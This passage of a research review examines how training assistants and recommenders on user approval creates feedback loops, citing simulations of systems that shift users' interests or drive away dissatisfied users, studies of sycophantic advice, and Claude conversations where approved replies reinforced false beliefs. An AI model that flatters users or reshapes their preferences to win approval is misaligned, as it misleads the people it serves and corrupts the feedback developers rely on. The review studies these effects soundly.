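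Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers make the comparison. In the simulations of *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), individual variety fell with every recommender and dataset when the researchers followed the same users over time and held constant how often they accepted recommendations. When users were compared only at the end, those who accepted recommendations more often could appear to have more varied choices. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) points out that ordinary A/B tests may also miss a feedback loop if data from both groups trains the next model.

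### Answers that change the users

Chaney and colleagues kept users' tastes fixed, but Jiang and colleagues let each recommendation change them. In their simulation, a user has an interest $\mu$ in each item and clicks on it with probability $\sigma(\mu)$. The interest then moves by a small amount $\delta$:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \mu_t + \delta & \text{after a click} \\ \mu_t - \delta & \text{if the user sees the item and does not click} \end{cases}$$

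For an item with $\delta = 0.01$, 100 more clicks than non-clicks raise the user's interest by 1, which would increase a 50% chance of clicking to 73%. Each click on such an item makes another more likely. Some items have a negative $\delta$, so clicking on them reduces the user's interest.

The system chose five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Under every method except random choice, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five items. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests changed them faster than UCB or Thompson sampling, which had to learn from clicks. Better predictions can therefore speed up this kind of loop, because the system recommends fewer items the user doesn't already like.

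Jiang and colleagues also proved that if the system keeps showing the same item, users' interests drift without limit under fairly mild conditions. The main condition is that strong interests tend to grow and weak ones to shrink. They did not show that people's interests behave this way, and someone who has heard a song a hundred times may well be tired of it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system will gain by changing its users instead of serving them better. Suppose half of an assistant's users approve 2% of its replies and the other half approve 0.5%, for an average of 1.25%. If the second group leaves, the approval rate rises to 2%, although no reply has improved.

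Krueger and colleagues first built a simple test. A program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. The program can therefore make its later task easier by making one prediction worse now. Ordinary training almost never led to this behaviour, because it corrected only the current error. But when the researchers trained many copies side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, programs that made their own future task easier scored well and multiplied.

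They then simulated a news site on which seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article visited less. Selecting among 20 copies of the recommender made its predictions more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests more and the makeup of the audience faster. The audience typically consisted of a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. The simulation's rules guaranteed some change of this kind, so the experiment shows that selection adds to it. Developers of assistants make a similar selection if they run several versions and keep the one with the most approvals a month later, even if each version was trained only on immediate verdicts.

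An assistant can also influence what people believe and then learn from those beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a group of people and an AI that update their beliefs on each other's. The result depends on

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ measure how much people and the AI trust one another. When this quantity was 0.9, the group's beliefs converged on the truth. When it was 1.1, every simulation converged on something false. With 101 agents, trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough to reach the threshold of 1. The danger is that people count the AI's answer as independent evidence when it partly repeats what they told it. This result and those of Jiang and Krueger come from theory and simulation. They show how such loops could work, not how common they are among people who use assistants.

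### Mistakes that become lessons

Developers who train on approval usually study one or a few rounds of updates. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated 127 runs, each covering between two weeks and a year of nightly updates to a small language model (Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters). Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt in words. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. At night, the model trained on those attempts and on recently selected ones from earlier days by adjusting a small set of added weights.

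Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product that fits a request. The scores below are average rewards out of 100 on 50 tasks outside the training set. The "plain" user reacted with one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome or stayed silent. The "realistic" user could also be vague, complain politely or give up with thanks.

| What decided which attempts became lessons | Simulated user | Average score on day 14 |
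|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | Plain | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | Plain | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgement | Plain | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | Plain | 23.1 |
| Nothing, as the model never trained | Plain | 14.2 |
| Separate reader of reactions, version 1 | Plain | 39.7 |
| Separate reader, version 2 | Realistic | 22.5 |
| Separate reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45.1 |

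Training on the true outcome gave a score of 62 or 63 with either kind of user. Models that judged themselves learned quickly and then got worse. Those that received no user feedback averaged 55 after a week and less than half that after two. In five runs that lasted a year, self-judging models that also received user feedback peaked at 52 around day 6, were back at their starting level by day 14, and finished at 5. A model that learned from true outcomes for a year finished at 61. None of the four designs for the added weights prevented the decline.

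The separate reader was a second small model that stayed fixed throughout each run. It saw the user's request and reaction but not what the assistant had done. With realistic users, version 2 sometimes mistook a user politely giving up for success. In one case, the assistant bought nothing for a shopper who wanted loafers, the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave the attempt the top score. In three of the five runs, the assistant trained on one to three such failures on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 the next day, and never recovered. The other two runs finished at 55 and 57.

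Kongsilp built version 3 to check first whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for version 2, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. A larger model doesn't automatically solve the problem. The 32-billion-parameter model that taught version 3 mistook about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions it had written itself for approval.

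After two weeks, four of the five runs with version 3 were at 53 to 60, close to the true-outcome runs. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. By day 60, the four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures, but they had about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for models trained on the true outcome. This scarcity may explain the decline, although version 1 runs with even fewer lessons held their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp proposes to test this by limiting a true-outcome model to two lessons a day.

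Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failed attempts among the examples a model learned from had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score. A value of −1 would mean that a higher share of failures always went with a lower score. The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Excluding the runs that learned from true outcomes weakened the correlation to −0.61.

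The first night gives cleaner evidence, because all models started at about the same level. Of 20 runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Twelve of the other thirteen ended at 28 or higher, and the one that ended lower never learned from anything.

The last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark where another model plays the customer. The customer sees the conversation but not the database that records whether the agent completed the task. Customers often sincerely thanked the agent after it had failed. One customer who wanted to cancel all upcoming flights said they needed nothing else, although the agent had not done so. Version 3 interpreted such reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples the agent learned from were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate on all test tasks fell from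 23% to 4%.

Learning from true outcomes did not fully prevent a decline either. The model's success rate fell from 23% to 13%, even though every lesson was correct. About three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, where small models succeed more often. Performance on airline tasks rose from 28% to 35%, but performance on telecom tasks, which the model never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. With only three runs per condition and no comparison run without training, these results are weak evidence for a general claim about uneven lessons.

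The study has a single author, whose company funded it, and it tested only small models with simulated users. Kongsilp also designed the WebShop user, and the labelling guide for version 3 contains an example almost identical to one of that user's give-ups, so the improvement over version 2 was not tested independently. Models with any judge except the true outcome got a second try after a rejected attempt and trained on the difference, which may explain some of the gap. In WebShop, the models learned little except to finish a purchase. They bought something on 19% of test tasks before training and on 99% after two weeks of training on true outcomes, but their purchases fitted the requests no better. If a model can learn a skill from a few examples, a few bad ones may also destroy it unusually easily.

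Still, the reader in the customer-service case understood the customers, so the finding does not depend on small models reading reactions badly. The customers had no way to check the result, like the user who asked whether two medicines were safe together.

Mistakes can also build up when a developer decides which updates to keep. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a rule under which the developer tests several candidate models and adopts the best one whenever it appears to beat the current model. Suppose every candidate is really 0.5 points worse than the current model, but noise makes the best of them look better in 40% of rounds. Performance then falls by 0.2 points per round on average, even though every adopted update looks like an improvement. Testing more candidates makes this error more likely, and using a larger test set makes it less likely. Reusing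 the same test questions may cause the opposite problem, where a model that once scored well by luck is hard to replace, like answer A after its three early approvals.

### Remedies and their limits

When a model has restricted its own data, the most direct remedy is random traffic like Pinterest's. The equivalent for an assistant is to choose at random among reviewed styles, but doing so on a small share of traffic yields few verdicts. Weighting the ordinary data may also help. In a preliminary test by Chaney and colleagues, weighting made users better off and less alike.

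Random traffic does less to stop a system from changing its users. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, even completely random recommendations made interests drift, though slowly. A little randomness made the perfectly informed recommender change interests faster, because the random choices uncovered items whose appeal grew more quickly with exposure. Steadily adding new items stopped the drift under Thompson sampling and UCB, because no item appeared often enough to cause it. An assistant writes new text every time, but it can repeat the same flattering tone indefinitely. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between separate groups of users so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in their simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

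Replaying older data can stop a model from forgetting skills that recent feedback doesn't cover, but older data from the same feedback loop has the same faults as the new data. Chaney and colleagues' recommenders trained on their entire history at each step and still made users' behavior too similar. Kongsilp's models replayed their 150 most recent training examples each night, and the run that collapsed with version 3 kept training on bad examples for 60 days. Examples that experts have written or checked are safer to replay. Balancing them across tasks might also prevent the narrowing that Kongsilp saw in customer service, but no experiment in the study tested this.

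A reference model limits how far training can move the assistant, provided that it stays the same from one update to the next. If the reference is instead the previous model, and each update can raise an answer's probability by up to a tenth, an answer that starts at 0.5% could reach almost 9% after 30 updates. Kongsilp's training had this weakness because its reference was the model from that morning. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulation that restarting from the original model in each round was the most robust approach, although it left less room for improvement. As the reward models became more accurate over successive rounds, training exploited their errors less, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds. The simulation used a judge that was right by definition, which a live assistant does not have.

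Keeping the judge outside the loop at least prevents the assistant from lowering the standard by which it is judged. Kongsilp's first reader was 82.6% accurate on a fixed set of reactions at the start and 82.8% accurate two weeks later. But version 2 was also fixed, and it accepted the failures that ruined three runs. A fixed judge can also go out of date, as the reward models for Meta's chat characters did within a month, so the developer has to refresh it with examples checked independently of the assistant. For work that users can't assess, such as a change to a booking, someone has to check the booking itself.

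## Combining feedback from different users and tasks

A single approval rate combines ratings from people who want different things. In a hypothetical example, casual chatters and programmers each send half of an assistant's requests, and the assistant can answer in two styles, A and B. Chatters approve of A 50% of the time and B 70%, while programmers approve of A 80% of the time and B 40%. Chatters rate 2% of answers, and programmers rate 0.5%.

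Out of 100,000 answers, split evenly between the styles, the developer gets 1,000 verdicts from chatters and 250 from programmers. Style A gets 350 approvals from 625 verdicts (56%), and style B gets 400 from 625 (64%). B scores higher because chatters gave 80% of the verdicts. If the developer weights each group by its share of requests, A scores higher, with 65% approval to B's 55%. If the assistant uses B for chat and A for programming, users approve 75% of its answers.

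A developer who combines feedback makes three separate decisions, even if they make some of them by default. One is whose clicks to count. For example, Liu and colleagues used chat logs from LMSYS, where people came to evaluate models, and from WildChat, where people came for everyday tasks. A developer who wants to serve everyday users might leave out clicks from people who are only testing the model.

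The developer must also decide how to weight the clicks that count. Weighting each click equally favours B, while weighting each request equally favours A. If each programmer sends four times as many requests as each chatter, chatters make up 80% of the people, and weighting each person equally favours B by 64% to 56%. The developer can't use statistics to decide whether to weight requests or people equally.

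The remaining decision is whether to use one policy for everyone. In the example, this matters as much as the choice of weights, because switching from B to A gains ten points and using both styles gains another ten. Using both styles also removes the need to agree on weights, since each group gets the style it prefers. But the assistant then has to recognise which group it is serving, and each style choice is based on fewer verdicts.

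### What a reward model learns when it can't see the group

A request to fix a function gives the programmer away, but the same question about mortgages may come from a banker or a first-time buyer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the model's inputs. A reward model that predicts single verdicts then learns a mixture. If $s_g$ is the share of verdicts that come from group $g$, its prediction for an answer $y$ is

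$$P(\text{approve } y) = \sum_g s_g \, P(\text{approve } y \mid g)$$

For style A, this is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 56%. The prediction is correct for the log as a whole, but no group approves A at that rate.

Models trained on comparisons mix the groups differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such a model ranks answers by their Borda count. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked lower. Here, the Borda count of an answer is the average probability that a rater prefers it to each of the other answers:

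$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

where $m$ is the number of answers. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to come up.

The result can differ from what most people want. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z in that order, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each rival 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. Y beats X only 40% of the time but always beats Z, so its count is 0.7 and the model ranks it first. Without Z, which nobody prefers to Y, the model would rank X first.

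The Borda result doesn't carry over to binary approval. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that a model fitted to individual scores by least squares learns the plain average over the hidden groups. Their paper is about comparisons, but the same proof covers clicks if an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, and the average is then the approval rate. Adding or removing answer Z would not change the scores of X and Y. The scores still depend on who gives feedback, and developers have less control over that with clicks than with annotators.

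Comparisons and single bits also differ in how they reflect strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant for college applicants, 80% of whom come from high-income families. These students would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, while the others badly need to know about it. With comparisons, the assistant learns the majority's preference and stops mentioning the grant.

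Binary approval can give a better result here. Suppose, with made-up rates, that high-income students approve 85% of answers that mention the grant and 90% of answers that don't, while low-income students approve 95% and 40%. If 80% of students are high-income, the average approval is 87% with the grant and 80% without it, so training on approval favors answers that mention the grant. But students who have never heard of the grant can't tell that an answer left it out. If low-income students therefore also approve 90% of the answers without it, those answers win by 90% to 87%.

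Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest detecting hidden context with reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. They measure what share of the variation in scores the answer itself explains. With one version of the method, this share was 0.89 for comparisons based on helpfulness, 0.77 for comparisons based on harmlessness, and only 0.53 for the two sets together. The drop revealed that the data mixed two standards, although the training data didn't label which comparisons used which standard.

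If each user gives only one click, an approval rate of 60% looks the same whether every user would approve six times in ten or six users in ten would always approve. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs several verdicts from the same users or other information about which group they belong to.

Some people may vote to steer the model rather than to rate the answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts can give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Coordinated voting does the most damage where few other people vote, so a developer should limit how much any group of accounts can change the reward.

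### Who leaves feedback

There is little public evidence about who clicks feedback buttons. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, describe user research on these feedback tools as scarce. In a study with eBay, they found that current tools were often hard to find, which favours people who explore menus. They also summarise a survey of 1,500 people from 75 countries, in which average scores for language models hid the preferences of minority groups. The survey shows that people disagree, but it can't show who would click unprompted, because its participants rated models for a study.

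Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, asked more directly who submits feedback to ChatGPT and why. Of their 526 respondents, 78% were aged 18 to 34 and 63% were men. But the researchers recruited them in May 2023 through social media, developer forums and a paid survey site, so the figures may reflect who answers such surveys.

The largest dataset comes from Microsoft. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot from 2024, and another 100,000 in which the user had clicked a thumbs up or down. They warned that the second sample could have strong selection bias, and they used it only to measure approval. A language model judged whether Copilot had completed each task, and the completion rates for each kind of work were consistent between the two samples. This is some evidence that,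 within a kind of work, the rated conversations were not unusually good or bad.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 Copilot users over six months of 2024 and found that frequent users differed from occasional ones from their first conversations. People who used Copilot on more days brought it more complex and professional tasks and had more conversations that a classifier marked as complete. Individual habits barely changed over time. The study didn't measure approval clicks, but someone who sends forty requests a week has forty times as many chances to click as someone who sends one. Unless frequent users click much less often per answer, they will dominate the feedback log.

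The mix of tasks also changed during those months. Simple lookups fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot conversations, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. The researchers attribute such shifts mainly to new users. An overall approval rate can therefore rise or fall even if the answers don't change, and weights based on old traffic go out of date.

Researchers outside the companies often rely on WildChat, which Hicke and Tomlinson found to be heavily skewed towards proficient users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that the demographic make-up of WildChat's users is unclear because they are anonymous. The Copilot studies don't supply the missing data on country and language, since one covers only the United States and the other only the English-language interface. A developer can at least use its own logs to compare each group's share of clicks with that group's share of requests.

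### Ways to keep groups apart

| Method | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The group behind each verdict, and each group's share of requests or people | A few verdicts may carry large weights |
| Separate baseline for each task | A task label, and enough verdicts for a reliable average | Tasks with large swings in approval still dominate |
| User or task features | Verdicts on each kind of answer from each group | Rare combinations have almost no data |
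| A model for each organisation | Many verdicts from one organisation | The model also learns that organisation's mistakes |
| Persona-conditioned rewards | Several past conversations with each user | It has nothing to say about new users |

Reweighting is the simplest method. Giving each chatter's verdict a weight of 0.625 and each programmer's a weight of 2.5 matches the equal traffic in the example. The 1,250 verdicts are then as informative as about 800 equally weighted ones. As in the bus survey, reweighting works only if the programmers who respond resemble those who don't.

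A developer can give each task its own baseline by subtracting the task's average approval from each verdict on that task. If the mix of prompts is fixed, this makes policy-gradient updates less noisy without changing their average. The baseline matters more when the assistant can influence what kind of conversation comes next, because without it the assistant could earn more approval by turning a coding question into friendly chat.

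Subtracting a baseline doesn't put tasks on the same scale. Suppose a warmer tone raises the heart rate from 2% to 3% in companionship chats but lowers it from 0.10% to 0.05% in coding. With equal traffic, the average reward rises by almost half a percentage point, with or without baselines, although coders give half as many hearts. If the developer divides each change by the task's usual rate, the changes become +50% and −50% and cancel out. Dividing is another choice about how to weight tasks, and it magnifies the noise in tasks with few hearts.

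Features let one model make different predictions for different groups. The assistant needs the same information when it answers, or it will still have to pick one style for everyone. Smaller differences between styles take more data to detect. If programmers approve of style A 80% of the time and style B 40% of the time, about ten verdicts on each would usually show that they prefer A. To separate 60% from 55%, a developer needs roughly 800 verdicts on each style. Doing this for every combination of ten languages and ten tasks would take 160,000 verdicts, or 160 million answers if users rate one answer in a thousand.

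A separate model for an organisation is practical when its members leave many verdicts, and Cursor plans to specialise its coding agent. For example, 500 programmers who each see 50 suggested edits a day would produce 25,000 verdicts daily. If 500 people each sent ten chat messages a day and gave a heart to one reply in a thousand, they would produce only five. A small organisation could instead store what it learns in an external memory, as the simulated bank agent did, and leave the model unchanged.

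### New users and small groups

Recommenders lack data on every new user, which researchers call the cold-start problem. A common solution is to start from the average over everyone and move towards the user's or group's own record as it grows. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group with $n$ verdicts is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{n\,p_{\text{group}} + k\,p_{\text{all}}}{n + k}$$

where $k$ sets how many verdicts the overall average is worth. Suppose the overall approval rate is 65% and $k$ is 40. A new group that has approved 9 answers out of 10 gets an estimate of 70%, because ten verdicts prove little. If the group later has 800 approvals out of 1,000, the estimate is 79%, close to its own rate.

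In the Yahoo news experiments, sharing weights between articles raised LinUCB's clicks in the deployment bucket only when data was scarce. Pooling data across groups of users is likewise most useful before each group has enough data of its own.

Some groups never give enough feedback. If Welsh speakers rarely ask legal questions, the formula will keep their estimate close to the overall average, however different their needs are. The developer can replace the overall average in the formula with the average for a more similar group, such as other people who ask legal questions, or pay Welsh speakers to judge a sample of answers.

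An assistant has one advantage over a recommender, because a new user can tell it that she is a beginner or wants short answers. Her early messages may also help. Hicke and Tomlinson cite a study of WildChat in which people's habits of expression formed within their first three to five conversations. But the way someone writes doesn't show which answers she would approve.

### Rewards that depend on the user's history

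*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a more personal approach at Meta, called RLHI. A language model read each WildChat user's conversations and wrote a persona, a short description of what the user seems to prefer. In a sample of 5,000 users, 60% seemed to want expert-level answers and 24% answers that a beginner could follow, while 50% seemed to want full answers and 36% concise ones. A model that ignored these differences would tend to follow the more common preference.

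For training on the personas, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt. A reward model scored the answers, using the persona as part of its input, and the Llama model learned through DPO to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. In another version, the Llama model rewrote answers that users had complained about and learned to prefer the rewrites to the originals.

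Jin and colleagues tested the results on later conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original answer. The table shows how often o3 preferred the new one.

| Training | Fits the user | Follows instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Reward that ignores the persona | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Reward that reads the persona | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |
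| Rewrites after complaints | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Rewrites, with the persona also supplied at test time | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |

Training that treated all users alike added 15.4 points to the overall score, and conditioning the reward on a persona added another 3.4. The persona made a larger difference to fit, adding 8.3 points. On two standard tests without user histories, the rewards with and without the persona gave nearly equal results, so personalisation didn't reduce general quality.

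The evidence that the persona itself helps is limited. The judge wrote a persona from the same kind of history and then checked which answer matched it, so a model could score well by following the persona even if the persona was wrong about the user. In a study with ten people, participants preferred answers from the model trained with persona-based rewards 74% of the time, but the alternative was answers from the untrained model. That comparison can't separate the benefit of the persona from the benefit of training.

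Rewrites from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount of data from 10 users, which suggests collecting feedback from many users rather than a few enthusiasts. Rewrites improved the score by 23.4 points with filtering and only 2.5 without it. One of the researchers' reasons for filtering was to remove feedback that conflicts with common expectations, but this may also remove the unusual preferences that personalisation is meant to serve.

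RLHI learns from messages and histories, not from clicks. With the persona-conditioned reward, the user never judges any of the 64 answers. A developer who has clicks could use them to check whether the persona predicts the user's next verdicts better than the average for her task does. Storing histories for this purpose reduces users' privacy and would also let a model learn which users reward flattery.

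### What approval can measure in different tasks

Weights and personas determine how much a verdict counts and for whom, but what a verdict means also depends on the task. For a birthday poem, the user's taste is the standard, so her approval is close to what the developer wants to measure. For code, tests can show whether the program works, and approval adds information that tests miss, such as whether the code is readable and fits the project.

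Approval is a much weaker measure of accuracy when users can't check the facts. In Microsoft's Copilot data, Tomlinson and colleagues found some of the highest shares of thumbs up for research into health, law and policy, and for writing and editing, and the lowest for visual design and data analysis. Users can spot the wrong content in a picture more easily than a wrong statement about the law. Copilot may also have been worse at visual design and data analysis, since a classifier used to rate task completion gave broadly similar rankings. However, the classifier's ratings were based only on the conversation, so it could have missed the same errors as users. A developer who pooled this feedback across tasks might conclude that legal answers need little work.

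The share of the reward that comes from approval can therefore vary by task. It might be large for poems, smaller for code with good tests, and zero for questions about drug doses, where experts would judge a sample of answers instead.

Hearts are harder to interpret in conversations about emotional support. Comforting the user is part of the purpose, so a heart is good evidence that a reply did that. It doesn't show whether she felt better a week later, or whether she called a friend or came back to the assistant every night instead. The developer would have to ask her later, with her consent, and even then she may not know what would have helped more. Hearts are also most common in these conversations, and Meta's heart-trained models gained most there, so a developer who pools hearts lets people seeking company shape how the assistant writes to everyone else.

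## When users approve of bad answers

A user can sincerely click thumbs up on an answer that leaves her worse off. She may like the answer because it took her side in a quarrel. She may thank the assistant for booking a flight when the booking has failed without her knowing. Or she may approve of a plan and regret it after following it. Correcting for which users respond or where the button is placed does not help with these clicks, because the user really did approve of something that didn't benefit her.

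### Engagement and satisfaction on older platforms

Researchers who work on recommender systems have studied a similar gap in engagement, meaning what people do on a platform, such as clicking, replying or staying longer. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl, although the guest would rather have it taken away. Refilling it would have been right if it had held salad.

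Their mathematical model divides each user into a reflective self and an impulsive one. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability $q$. While interested, it gets an average value $\bar{v}$ from each item, and each item also costs it $W$, the value of doing something else. Once it has had enough, the user stays only as long as the items tempt the impulsive self, which each one does with probability $p$. For someone who uses the platform, the expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are

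$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

For example, let $\bar{v} = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$. Without temptation, the user views 5 items and gets a benefit of 5. The platform can double the session to 10 items by holding her real interest for longer ($q = 0.9$), which doubles her benefit to 10. It can also double the session by making the items more tempting ($p = 5/6$), which reduces her benefit to zero. The platform observes a session of 10 items in both cases. If it makes the items even more tempting, she stops visiting.

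Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that only wants to make its users happy, so the failure comes from misreading their behaviour. They also show that temptation isn't always harmful. If more tempting items are also more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point before they diverge. The model shows how this gap can arise but doesn't estimate how often it does.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

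Twitter's own tests found that ranking tweets by engagement made people spend more time on the site. But users rated the tweets it chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets, and rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranking also favoured tweets that expressed anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) or hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24).

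The researchers then simulated a feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It had less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but mostly because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced this hostility, without showing readers more from their own side. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the simulated feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets per person.

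A later study of the site, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that the feed amplified content that conflicted with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. This may be because these users reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm then shows them more like these. The researchers have not tested this explanation directly.

A developer would make a similar mistake by rewarding long conversations, since a user may keep writing because the assistant keeps getting things wrong. In Kleinberg's model, a return visit is a better sign because the reflective self decides whether to come back, but it shows only that the user expects some benefit, however small. A thumbs up is more deliberate than either, and closer to the ratings in the Twitter survey. Those ratings were also biased, though, because people asked to hear less from their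 opponents.

### Advice that takes the user's side

People who ask an assistant for advice often want to hear that they are right. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers thought the poster was in the wrong. The researchers tested a version of GPT-4o from before the April 2025 update that users criticised as too flattering, so the problem is not specific to that update.

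The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes, then read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. The table compares participants who received agreement with those who received disagreement.

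| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from an AI or a person | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, ratings differed by about one point on a seven-point scale for feeling in the right and half a point for making amends. Neither the tone nor the supposed source of the reply significantly changed the effect on how people judged themselves, so a developer probably can't solve the problem by making the assistant less chatty or reminding users that it is an AI.

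In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants in the first and third experiments rated agreeing replies 9% higher for quality than disagreeing ones. Participants' stated likelihood of using the agreeing AI again was 13% higher, and their trust in it was 6% to 9% higher. They described it as objective or fair about as often as the disagreeing AI.

A small advantage in ratings can build up over repeated training. Suppose users approve 65% of replies that agree with them and 60% of candid ones. An assistant starts by writing each kind half the time. In every round, the developer trains it to imitate the approved replies. After 20 rounds, it would agree with users 83% of the time.

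The live experiment did not test how users would rate tactful, balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues instructed the disagreeing AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiment compared support with condemnation. Some of the difference in willingness to make amends may also come from the condemnation rather than the support. Nobody had established who was at fault in these real conflicts, so being less willing to apologise was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers measured intentions straight after the chat and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

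### Approval in real conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in everyday use of Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where the study's lead researcher worked. They measured what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will lead a user to believe something false, make a value judgement that isn't really her own, or act against her values. For example, the assistant might agree that the government is following her, declare her partner a narcissist, or write every message she sends to an ex. Asking the assistant for advice or deferring to it does not in itself count as disempowering.

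The researchers measured the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or what she does afterwards. They took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A smaller model filtered out irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two harms was rarer, though above one in 10,000. Including moderate cases, potential for at least one of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those on software development. There were signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their values in 0.018%.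 The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking advice may never tell the assistant.

The researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations overall. This held across subjects.

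When the transcript showed signs of actual harm, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. The share of thumbs up was well below average where users had made value judgements or acted against their own values, but still above average where they had adopted a false belief. Part of this contrast follows from the method, since the signs of unwanted actions and judgements often included expressions of regret. But the contrast is also plausible in itself. A user can tell the advice was bad if her ex blocks her after she sends a message the assistant wrote, while someone who has come to believe that her neighbours are spying on her may remain grateful to the assistant that agreed.

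These findings do not show that the disempowering content caused the higher ratings. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and there is no record of how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People also chose whether to leave a rating, so conversations with problems may be over-represented.

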